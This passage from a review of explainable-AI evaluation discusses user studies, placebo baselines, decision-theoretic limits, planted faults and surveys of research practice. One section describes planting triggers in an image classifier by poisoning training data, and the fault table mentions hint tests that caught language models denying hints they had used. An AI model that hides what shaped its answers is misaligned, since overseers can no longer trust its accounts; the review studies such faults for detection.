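In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies, each with 50 people, on explanations of image classifiers. Most used photographs of birds, whose species are hard for non-experts to tell apart. The researchers left out the species names so that people had to rely on the explanations.

The study compared GradCAM with three classifiers that have built-in explanations. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the image and displays it as a heat map. ProtoPNet matches regions of the image with patches from training photographs, and ProtoTree does the same in a series of yes-or-no steps. In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible answers and chose the one they thought was right, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the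 time.

| Method (bird photographs) | Accepted when the model was right | Accepted when it was wrong | Chose the right answer of four when the model was right | Chose it when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | not reported |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | not reported |

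People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every explanation method. Kim and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, a tendency to read an explanation as support for the answer that comes with it. But no group judged the predictions without explanations, because participants weren't shown the species names and would have had nothing else to go on. People may accept most answers from a computer anyway, and we can't tell from this study how much the explanations added to that tendency.

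The comparison between right and wrong predictions does not depend on such a group. People accepted right predictions about 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones with ProtoPNet, but only 5 points more often with GradCAM. Yet GradCAM did best in the four-way choice when the model was right, so which method seems better depends on the task.

GradCAM's results also show that an explanation can help people identify what a model predicts without helping them tell whether it is right. When the model was wrong, people who saw the four GradCAM maps identified its answer 53.6% of the time, about twice as often as by guessing, but found the correct answer only 26.4% of the time, which is close to chance.

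Participants overestimated how much they had learned. Their average rating of their own understanding of the method fell from 3.8 to 3.5 on a five-point scale after they saw their scores.

### False trust in written explanations

People who ask a language model a hard question often cannot check the answer and can judge it only by the accompanying text. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, reproduced this situation with mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high-school graduates, who could follow an argument about such a problem but would rarely be able to solve it.

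Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek-R1. The researchers fixed its accuracy at 50% by choosing four right and four wrong answers, and paid $0.25 for each correct judgement on top of a basic fee. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the other four were a random selection. There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answers, and the others also saw one of the following:

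- the full reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote before answering
- a summary of that reasoning by another model, which resembles what many commercial chatbots display
- an argument for the answer, which a third model wrote afterwards
- arguments for and against the answer, also written afterwards.

False trust is the share of wrong answers among all the answers that people accepted:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements |
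|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues found that false trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. They suggest that these people knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures therefore do not support their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments increase false trust. The full reasoning made people accept more right answers but did not change how many wrong answers they accepted. The one-sided argument raised the acceptance of wrong answers, but only from 54.2% to 58.0%.

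They also describe the two-sided arguments as the only explanations that improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw these arguments did accept the fewest wrong answers. But those who saw the full reasoning made just as many correct judgements overall, and those who saw the summary also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, though the changes were smaller. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the 7-point difference between two-sided arguments and no explanation could easily have arisen by chance.

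The rates of false trust also depend on the fixed accuracy. If the model were right 90% of the time and people who saw its reasoning accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, false trust would be

(0.1 × 0.54) / (0.1 × 0.54 + 0.9 × 0.75) ≈ 7%

instead of 42%. The two acceptance rates are therefore more informative than false trust itself, although they might change too if people learned that the model was usually right.

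People's opinions of the explanations were again a poor guide. In 83% of cases, participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning. But a different model wrote the argument after DeepSeek-R1 had answered, so the argument could not be a record of how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answer. People tended to accept an answer when they found the full reasoning helpful, whether or not the answer was right. In those cases they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they did not find the reasoning helpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

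### Baselines, placebos and realistic users

These experiments can establish different things, largely because they use different comparison groups. Comparing people who see an explanation with people who don't shows whether the explanation changes their performance, but not whether its content matters, since any chart or paragraph might make people read more slowly or take the system more seriously. Researchers can separate the effect of the content from the effect of seeing any explanation by using a placebo explanation, which has the same form but no information about the model.

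Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, used such a placebo in a study with 796 participants. Each person saw explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb listing prices, and chose the model they thought would be more accurate in practice. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The final test used New York listings, so the New York model was the right choice. Each explanation was a bar chart of the most important features. In the placebo group, the bar lengths were random.

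Two groups saw the weights of simple linear models, called ridge and lasso, and another saw SHAP scores for a more complicated model. Half of the participants worked with 19 numerical features and the rest with eight additional ones, most of them categories. The table gives the share of right choices in each group:

| Number of features | SHAP | Lasso | Ridge | Random bars (placebo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
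| 19 | 52.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% | 49.5% |
| 27 | 69.5% | 54.3% | 46.7% | 60.2% |
| Both together | 61.6% | 54.2% | 50.9% | 54.8% |

With 27 features, people who saw random bars, the placebo, chose correctly 60.2% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suspect that they picked the model with the lower error displayed on the screen, despite instructions not to rely on it. That strategy would have been right in five of ten comparisons with 19 features and six of ten with 27, which closely matches the placebo results. With 27 features, SHAP's advantage was 9.3 percentage points over the placebo, but would have been 19.5 points over a coin toss. The ridge weights were 13.5 points worse than the placebo. Ridge had the best result with 19 features and the worst with 27, so the results of even a well-controlled study may not generalise to slightly different data.

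In an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. This experiment also included a placebo, in which some people saw words highlighted at random. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed the data and found that random highlights raised people's accuracy by 7 percentage points, compared with 10 points for highlights from LIME. The confidence intervals overlap, so much of LIME's benefit may not have depended on which words it highlighted.

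*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that a group without explanations is too weak a comparison for satisfaction ratings, because almost any explanation that is not obviously false will make people more satisfied. It proposes a stronger baseline.

A sound study also needs both right and wrong predictions, and should report results for each separately. If the model is always right, people who accept every prediction get a perfect score. A single accuracy figure can hide differences in how often people catch errors, as it did in Buçinca and colleagues' meal study.

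Finally, the participants should resemble the people who will use the explanations. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal version of their study would involve bird experts who had a reason to identify birds. Dinu and colleagues describe their result as one about novices comparing ranked lists of features. A radiologist might notice things in a saliency map that these participants would miss, or might ignore the map.

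Most studies do not meet these standards. In *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 papers with user studies of AI explanations. They report that most studies did not compare explanations with a baseline or placebo, were hard to reproduce and did not discuss their limitations. Most also did not closely reflect real users and applications. They still consider user studies essential, and want researchers to improve them and rely less on automatic measures.

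### Accurate explanations that do not help

Comparing an explanation with ground truth can show that it is accurate, but not whether people notice the important part, understand it or draw the right conclusion from it. The formula for the price of a flat described every prediction completely and exactly, so it would have passed any test against the true cause. Only an experiment with people could reveal that it made them worse at correcting errors. Kim and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how well GradCAM's maps coincided with the objects in the photographs and how confident people were in the predictions. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), even fully correct explanations helped only some participants to predict what a simulated AI would do.

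People can also perform well with an explanation that is not faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of random punctuation marks illustrates.

If people do no better with an explanation than without it, the explanation may be uninformative, or the interface may be at fault, as in the experiments with flats. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, students could not look back at the explained examples while answering, and some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. The prototype explanations raised scores only in the counterfactual test, and Hase and Bansal suggest this may be because the explanations stayed next to the question there.

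The users may also have too little knowledge to benefit, or so much that they need no help. In Palod and colleagues' study, people who said they knew the solution to a problem judged 80% of the answers correctly without an explanation. Those who said they could not solve it judged 47% correctly without an explanation and 59% with the full reasoning. These groups were small and self-selected, but a study of experts alone would have left much less room for an explanation to improve accuracy.

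The task can also limit how much an explanation helps. If people already make nearly the best possible decisions, or if the available information has little bearing on the decision, even a perfect explanation cannot improve their decisions much.

### Calculating how much an explanation could help

Guo and colleagues propose to calculate this limit before testing anyone. Their method comes from decision theory, which studies how to choose actions under uncertainty. The researcher first specifies the possible states of the world, the available actions and a score u(a, s) for taking action a in state s. Two quantities then describe an ideal decision-maker, who knows all the relevant probabilities and always chooses the action with the highest expected score:

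R₀ = the best average score without any information about the individual case

R_X = the best average score with the information X about each case

The difference R_X − R₀ is the most that information about individual cases can add.

One of their examples is the decision to perform a biopsy. The score is 1 if the biopsy finds the disease, 0 if it finds nothing, and 0.5 if the doctor does not perform one. Suppose that 40% of scans look suspicious and 80% of those patients have the disease, while only 10% of the other patients do. Overall, 38% of the patients are ill. Without the scans, a biopsy for everyone would score 0.38 on average and a biopsy for nobody 0.5, so R₀ is 0.5. With the scans, the best policy is a biopsy for the suspicious cases only:

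R_X = 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62

The information in the scans can therefore raise the score by at most 0.12. These figures are invented, but Guo and colleagues used real hospital records and estimated about the same gain, roughly a quarter of the baseline score.

An explanation cannot raise R_X. A saliency map is calculated from the scan and the network's answer, so it adds no information about the patient, and an ideal decision-maker would have no use for it. A map can help doctors only if they fail to extract everything the scan contains and the map helps them extract more. If doctors already score 0.60 in the example, even the best map can add only 0.02, so a study that finds no benefit would be weak evidence against the map.

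In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post by Jessica Hullman, one of the three, she describes how to use these quantities in practice:

1. Check that R_X − R₀ is large. If it is small, choose another task.
2. Collect people's decisions without explanations, and calculate how well an ideal decision-maker could do with those decisions alone. If this is already close to R_X, people have little left to learn from the cases.
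3. Run a randomised experiment in which some people receive the explanation and others do not.
4. Compare the measured effect with the limits from the first two steps.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to two published experiments. In Lai and Tan's experiment on hotel reviews, people's unaided decisions captured only about 20% of the available information, and all the explanations improved their accuracy. In the other experiment, Bansal and colleagues asked people whether product reviews were positive. Most of the explanations contained almost no information beyond what people's own decisions reflected, and their effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 1. Guo and colleagues say that their method would have predicted this failure, but they already knew the results. Correctly predicting the results of new experiments would be more convincing.

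The limit R_X − R₀ depends only on the task, so it is the same for a faithful map, an unfaithful one and a placebo. It can show that a task is unsuitable, but not that an explanation is good. To compare explanations, Guo and colleagues also calculate how well an ideal decision-maker could do with each explanation alone, but they warn that the resulting ranking may not match how much the explanations help real people.

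R_X is also difficult to estimate. With detailed data such as X-rays, every case is unique, so a simple estimate would make it look as if the scan determines the diagnosis perfectly. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases and checking the result on new data, so the limit depends on how well the groups preserve the relevant details. Doctors may also know things missing from the records, such as how ill a patient looks, and could therefore exceed the calculated limit. To account for this, the researchers check whether adding people's decisions to the recorded information would raise the ideal score, and use the higher limit if it does.

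The calculation requires an agreed score. A reader of Hullman's post objected with an example in which an AI adviser correctly predicts that a student would regret choosing physics, because the department mistreats women. If she learned the reason, she might enrol out of indignation. Her decision would score worse on the adviser's measure, but it would reflect values that the measure left out. Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should cover cases in which the researcher has specified the decision wrongly. Rejected loan applicants present the same difficulty, because they have a legal right to the real reasons whether or not these help them make a better decision.

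## Studies that judge the same explanations in more than one way

Two studies may disagree about an explanation method simply because they used different models, pictures or participants. A few research teams have reduced this problem by judging the same explanations, or explanations of the same kind of fault, in two ways. They usually score the explanations against a reference answer and also ask people to use them to make a decision.

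### Planted faults and quality testers

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues built several faults into image classifiers and checked whether explanations revealed them. For one fault, they placed every bird in the training images in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The resulting network could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without an animal, so it had learned the backgrounds.

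Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from 15 explanation methods with two masks, using the structural similarity index, on which 1 means identical. In the plain mask, all the importance was on the background and none on the animal. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, and the other two scored below 0.08. The weighted mask was the plain mask multiplied by the method's own map of the background without an animal. Every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against it, and the researchers concluded that the maps identify the background. But this comparison is partly between each method and itself. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of an image, had the highest score against the weighted mask and the second lowest against the plain one.

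The researchers also recruited 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells classifiers of dog breeds. The testers saw photographs with the model's predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. The table gives the median ratings for three of the five models:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
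|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most people who saw the model that relied on the background said the maps did not highlight what they had expected. The maps therefore revealed something odd according to both the mask scores and the testers' comments. But the ratings varied widely, and some people still recommended the model.

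People rejected the other faulty models more firmly, mainly because they saw wrong labels on the dogs. The maps could not have helped much with the model trained on wrong labels, because maps of the same image from networks trained on correct and wrong labels had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99.

The most likely reason the testers hesitated over the background is that a classifier with this fault can still name the breeds correctly, so the maps may be the only warning. Adebayo and colleagues add that people might rely more on maps in a subject they know less about than dogs. The comparison is also indirect, because the testers judged classifiers of dog breeds, while the mask scores came from the network for birds and dogs.

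Zhou and colleagues dispute that the masks are correct ground truth. They found that a model trained on the birds and dogs could reach high accuracy from the animals alone, the backgrounds alone, or both. The 97% accuracy on empty backgrounds shows that the network can use the background, but not that it ignores the animal. A map that gives some credit to the dog may therefore be right, although the plain mask counts this as an error. They also point out that cutting a dog out of a background leaves a dog-shaped hole, which still reveals the animal.

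This objection weakens the mask scores more than the result with people. A network that recognises backgrounds so well probably relies on them to some extent, and a buyer would want to know that. Photographs of dogs against the sky would show whether the network follows the dog or the background when they conflict.

### Cues that the user does not know about

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured reliance on a cue more directly. They added a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs that lacked it, and counted how often the prediction switched to the class associated with the cue. They called a network faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue. This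 test largely answers the objection from Zhou and colleagues, because it measures the cue's effect on the output.

The table gives structural similarities for the hospital tag on hand X-rays, from which the network estimates how mature the bones are:

| What the researchers compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided BackProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map of a faulty network and the tag's position, on images with the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
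| Map of a normal network and the tag's position, on images with the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Maps of a faulty and a normal network, on images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag when a faulty network used it, but they also highlighted it substantially when a normal network did not. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). A developer who saw the tag highlighted therefore could not tell whether the network relied on it. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

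The last row simulates a developer who has no images with the tag. If the two networks' maps look alike, the developer gets no warning. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not warn of an unknown tag. However, three of the methods had similarities below 0.4, which are weak by the paper's own scale, so their maps differed noticeably. A better argument for the conclusion is that a developer usually has only one network, and no map can highlight a tag that is missing from the picture.

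They then asked 200 people to rate classifiers of dog breeds on the same scale as before. About half had trained a machine-learning model themselves. A random group received a warning about possible spurious cues, and the others did not. Some people saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, affects the prediction of a class. Others saw the training images that had influenced a prediction most, and a control group saw only the predictions. These were the median ratings:

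| What people saw | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, which indicates more caution but not rejection. The paper marks these results as statistically significant. The influential training images also lowered the normal model's rating to 3, so some of this caution was unrelated to the fault.

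The two ways of judging agreed on TCAV, because the automatic tests also found that it detected the visible cues when someone tested for them. They disagreed on SmoothGrad, whose maps matched the tag well, yet people who had a warning still gave the faulty model a 3. SmoothGrad's false alarms are a likely reason. TCAV produced fewer of them, and its score for a named cue leaves less to interpret, but somebody has to think of the cue first.

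*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues. It proposes a score for comparing how well very different types of explanation do this. A good score would show that the explanations contain a signal, but not that a user would notice it.

*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added coughs to speech recordings so that an emotion classifier came to rely on them. The explanations located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92, and according to the paper, they should expose the problem to a developer or user who did not know about it. But a classifier trained on the original recordings also gave some importance to a cough, so a user would have to decide how much importance is suspicious, as with the hospital tag.

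### Automatic scores and human accuracy

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether maps that overlap well with human marks also help people. They asked 320 lay people to judge whether a classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and most also saw a heat map or the three most similar training images from the predicted class. One kind of heat map came from a program that highlights the most conspicuous object and has no access to the classifier, so it served as a placebo. Only a third of the labels in the pool of images were correct. The table gives the average accuracy:

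| Shown with the label and confidence | Everyday photographs | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Most conspicuous object (placebo) | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal Perturbation searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the classifier's confidence. Neither it nor GradCAM did significantly better than the placebo on everyday photographs. Eleven machine learning experts also did better with similar images (77%) than with GradCAM (68%), although only five or six used each kind of explanation.

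These results depend on the mix of images. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the images they had altered to fool the classifier and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs, the best heat map raised accuracy on everyday photographs from 84.8% to 88.8%.

They then took 150 correctly labelled photographs from each dataset and measured how well the maps matched boxes that people had drawn around the objects. For GradCAM on everyday photographs, human accuracy correlated at 0.22 with IoU, 0.21 with the pointing game, and 0.15 with a measure that counts a map as correct if its IoU is above 0.5. For GradCAM on dogs and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, the correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.07. The strongest correlation, 0.22, accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

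The most likely reason is that people can usually find the object without a map. They often made the right decision even when the map missed the object almost entirely. The comparison also leaves out wrong labels, so it can't show whether better maps help people catch errors. Some maps had only two viewers, which makes the measured accuracy for those images very imprecise and pushes the correlations towards zero. The true relationship may therefore be somewhat stronger, but overlap with human marks was still a poor substitute for testing people.

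Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, masked photographs of happy and angry faces to show only the pixels that an explanation ranked highest. The visible share rose from 5% to 60% of the image in ten steps. At each step, 62 people named the emotion or chose "I don't know", and a network classified the same masked image.

People did best with the pixels chosen by Guided BackProp and worst with those chosen by the plain gradient. In between was layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's output among the pixels by working backwards through its layers. The methods had no stable order when judged by the network's results, and the plain gradient was sometimes best. According to the paper's title, the two kinds of measure "are not correlated", but the paper compares average ranks and reports no correlation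 coefficient.

The automatic scores may have failed here because the network was so poor and there were only ten photographs, which left little to measure. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2019), a longer account of the experiment, gives figures that imply the network classified 59% of 114 faces correctly. Answering "happy" every time would have been correct for 61% of them.

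The test with people measures how easily they can recognise a face from a few pixels, so its result is also no evidence of faithfulness. Guided BackProp's maps tend to preserve edges, which gives it an advantage on this test. The method failed the randomisation check again in the 2020 debugging study by Adebayo and colleagues, so the test with people favoured a method whose faithfulness is in doubt.

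People also gave the same wrong answer as the network more often with Guided BackProp. Biessmann and Refiano interpret this as a bias towards the algorithm. But the screen showed only the masked face and the answer buttons, so people could not have copied the network's prediction. They also chose "I don't know" less often with Guided BackProp, which would increase the number of both right and wrong answers.

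Automatic scores that use no reference answer do not predict people's opinions well either. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) studied explanations that describe how an input would have to change for the output to change. Diversity, a common measure, correlated negatively with people's satisfaction on one dataset and positively on another. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) examined analysts' reactions to explanations based on Shapley values. None of the standard automatic criteria was associated with higher ratings of clarity or confidence, and confidence was lower when explanations named fewer features. According to the paper, such criteria are still useful for debugging.

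### Recognising a planted trigger

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in an image classifier by altering a small part of its training data. For example, a smiley sticker made the classifier label an image "bullfrog", and a fork in the image could lead to the label "cicada". Other triggers were styles applied to the whole image, such as the look of elephant skin.

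They first tested 16 feature attribution methods on images with stickers, and measured how well each method's attribution map correlated with a mask of the sticker's position. Only occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and measures the change in the output, consistently beat an edge detector. Five other methods, including LIME and the plain gradient, were modestly better than the edge detector on average.

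The researchers then used a different type of tool, which needs no image containing the trigger. These tools compute or search for pictures that push the classifier towards a chosen answer, so they explain its general behaviour rather than a single prediction. Each of ten groups of 100 people saw pictures from one of nine such tools or from all nine together. For each trigger, they chose from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. No single tool let people identify the right trigger more than half of the time, and none worked for the style triggers.

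Both results are discouraging, but they concern different tools, so we cannot tell from the study whether a tool that matches a mask well also helps people find the cue. Choosing from eight options is also easier than finding an unknown cue without a list that contains the answer, as a developer must. Casper and colleagues add that planted triggers tend to have unusually strong effects, which may make them easier to find than real faults.

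They also tried to replace the participants with CLIP, a model that matches pictures with other pictures or with text. CLIP did worse than people and was less consistent, so someone who relied on it could have dismissed a picture that people would have understood.

### Correct explanations and misread reasoning

Baer and colleagues constructed explanations that looked like feature attributions for a simulated AI, varied how closely these matched the known truth, and asked people to predict the AI's decisions. Less correct explanations reduced the number of people who predicted well, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Comparison with the truth and human evaluation therefore broadly agreed, but some differences in correctness did not affect people's understanding.

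An average would hide this pattern. If half of the participants score 90% and the other half 50%, the average is 70%, although nobody scored near that. A plausible reason for the split is that people must work out how to use an explanation before a more accurate one can help them.

A model's written reasoning can seem clear and still mislead readers. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, used counterfactual measurements to determine which steps in a model's reasoning influenced later steps, then asked people to identify those steps. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions where people largely agreed, the majority answer was right only 42% of the time, so agreement between readers was weak evidence that they had understood the reasoning.

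Readers probably assume that a step matters if the argument needs it, but a model may produce the next step without using the earlier one. The reference may also contain errors. If the measurements changed only one step at a time, they could have missed redundant steps, as with the OR function.

In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) tested whether one model's reasoning leads other models to the same answer. They gave five models medical calculation problems along with another model's reasoning, with any stated answer removed. Agreement between the models rose from 25% to as much as 66%. The models also followed reasoning that was wrong. GPT-OSS-20B solved 43% of the problems with its own reasoning but only 24% with reasoning from a much smaller model.

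In a user study, 15 researchers in computer science or healthcare rated four kinds of reasoning for clarity, ease of following and their confidence that they had understood it. They gave higher ratings to the kinds that produced more agreement between models. This pattern rests on only four data points, and Pal and colleagues advise caution. The study also could not show whether people prefer reasoning that leads to right answers, because all four kinds led the five models to similar average accuracy, between 38% and 40%.

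The most likely reason for the match is that people and models both respond to a text that leads clearly to one conclusion. Neither test shows whether the conclusion is right or whether the text describes how the original model reached it.

### Which faults each way can detect

The table applies these and earlier results to five faults. Each entry is based on a particular study, so a "yes" means that the researchers detected the fault, not that others always will. In the table, "ground-truth comparison" means comparison with known causes, not with human marks.

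| Fault | Informal inspection | Ground-truth comparison | Human evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful method | Unreliable: in the 2018 randomisation tests, some maps still showed the bird after the network had lost everything it had learned. | Yes: the hand-built network of Zhang and colleagues exposed settings that made methods fail. | Unreliable: people did about as well with a placebo map as with GradCAM in the study by Nguyen and colleagues. |
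| Spurious cue known in advance | Partly: maps in the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues highlighted a visible tag, but also did so for networks that ignored it. | Yes, if the cue is conspicuous: *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* located planted coughs with an AUC of 0.92. | Depends on the method: with a warning, people rejected the faulty model only if they had TCAV, as Adebayo and colleagues found in 2022. |
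| Unknown spurious cue | Sometimes: Lapuschkin and colleagues found a copyright tag on pictures of horses. | Only in a rehearsal: Adebayo and colleagues had to plant the cues themselves in 2022. | Weakly: without a warning, people in the same 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues became more cautious but did not reject the faulty model. |
| True but unusable explanation | Unreliable: the short, exact formula in the study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues looked simple, but made people worse at correcting errors. | No: the fully correct explanations of Baer and colleagues matched the known truth, although many people could not use them. | Yes, with a task: Baer and colleagues found that only some people predicted well with these explanations. |
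| Persuasive but false explanation | Unreliable: readers in the study by Levy and colleagues identified the influential steps hardly more often than by guessing. | Yes, for the cause tested: *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* describes hint tests that caught models denying hints they had used. | Not with ratings: people rated invented explanations of film recommendations highest in the study by Wardatzky and colleagues. |

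## How often each way is used, what it costs and whether results repeat

Each way of judging misses faults that another can detect, so a thorough paper would use more than one, but few do. Danilevsky and colleagues found that 32 of the 50 papers on language processing they reviewed either did not evaluate their explanations or inspected them only informally. Twelve compared explanations with ground truth and nine tested them with people. These 21 evaluations came from the other 18 papers, so at least three papers did both.

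Nauta and colleagues covered more kinds of model. They searched the titles of papers from twelve major AI conferences between 2014 and 2020, and read 312 that introduced an explanation method. A third of the 312 papers relied on examples alone, 58% used some quantitative measure, and 22% had a user study. Only 23% of the user studies involved experts in the relevant field, or about 5% of all the papers. The share of papers that relied on examples alone fell over the period, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%.

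The 33% for inspection in Nauta and colleagues' survey is not directly comparable with the 64% in Danilevsky and colleagues' survey. The 64% includes papers with no evaluation, and Nauta and colleagues counted many kinds of measure as quantitative, including the length of an explanation.

Researchers can also use a quantitative measure without knowing what drove the model's output. In a slightly wider set of 361 papers, most researchers who had a reference answer were testing plausibility. Nauta and colleagues list about 60 papers that compared explanations with what domain knowledge would suggest, but only 18 that used synthetic data with a known rule and seven that explained a model simple enough to read directly.

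### Why the counts of human studies differ

Two newer surveys report fewer human studies. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found them in 128 of 18,254 papers. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, found them in 11% of 617 papers. The four surveys drew on very different pools:

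| Survey | Papers counted | Share with a human study |
|---|---|---|
| Danilevsky and colleagues | 50 papers from language-processing conferences | 18% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers with new methods from twelve AI conferences, 2014–2020 | 22% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers and preprints from a general database, covering about a decade | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 papers from three machine-learning conferences, mostly 2023–2024 | 11% |

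Suh and colleagues' pool included any paper whose title or abstract mentioned explainable, interpretable or transparent AI, whether or not it introduced an explanation method. They searched the titles and abstracts for signs of a human study and read only the 253 papers that matched. Of these, 128 had tested explanations with people, 109 had not, and 16 were off topic.

The second search probably missed many studies. It required a word such as "human" or "user" just before one such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". The search terms did not include "study", so an abstract that mentioned only a "user study" would not have matched. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) uses that phrase for an experiment with 1,200 people. Other papers describe their user study only in the main text. Pičulin and colleagues found 607 papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh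 and colleagues did.

Suh and colleagues reply that the true share would be only 7% even if they had missed nine out of ten studies. This is a fair defence of their general point, but it means 0.7% is a minimum rather than an estimate.

Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do. When they checked 25 of its answers by hand, they agreed with 22. They checked only about one answer per question, which gives little idea of how accurate the count of user studies is. They also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

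The same procedure gave about 19% for a 2025 computer vision conference and 20% for a 2025 language processing conference. These percentages match 5 of 26 papers and 11 of 56, so they are rough. For AI conferences, a share between 10% and 20% is more realistic than 0.7%, and there is no sign in the surveys that it has grown.

Faithfulness tests were much more common, with 56% of the 617 papers claiming to perform one. The language model recorded these claims but not whether the tests were sound.

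### What practitioners do

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods in a recent project, most of them academics. They asked how these people had checked that the explanations were correct, and allowed more than one answer:

| Answer | People |
|---|---|
| Compared the explanations with expert knowledge | 15 |
| Ran sanity checks relevant to the subject | 13 |
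| Used a quantitative metric | 12 |
| Ran a user study | 4 |
| Did not check, but expected them to be correct because they matched expectations | 5 |
| Did not check, and were not sure | 3 |

The five people in the second-to-last row treated plausibility as evidence of faithfulness. Fifteen of the 34 said they hadn't known how to check the quality of an explanation. Eighteen chose a method based on its ease of use or documentation, 16 on its popularity and 10 on the research behind it.

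Even so, 26 said that the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer the survey. The survey also collected opinions rather than measuring any benefit.

### Cancer imaging

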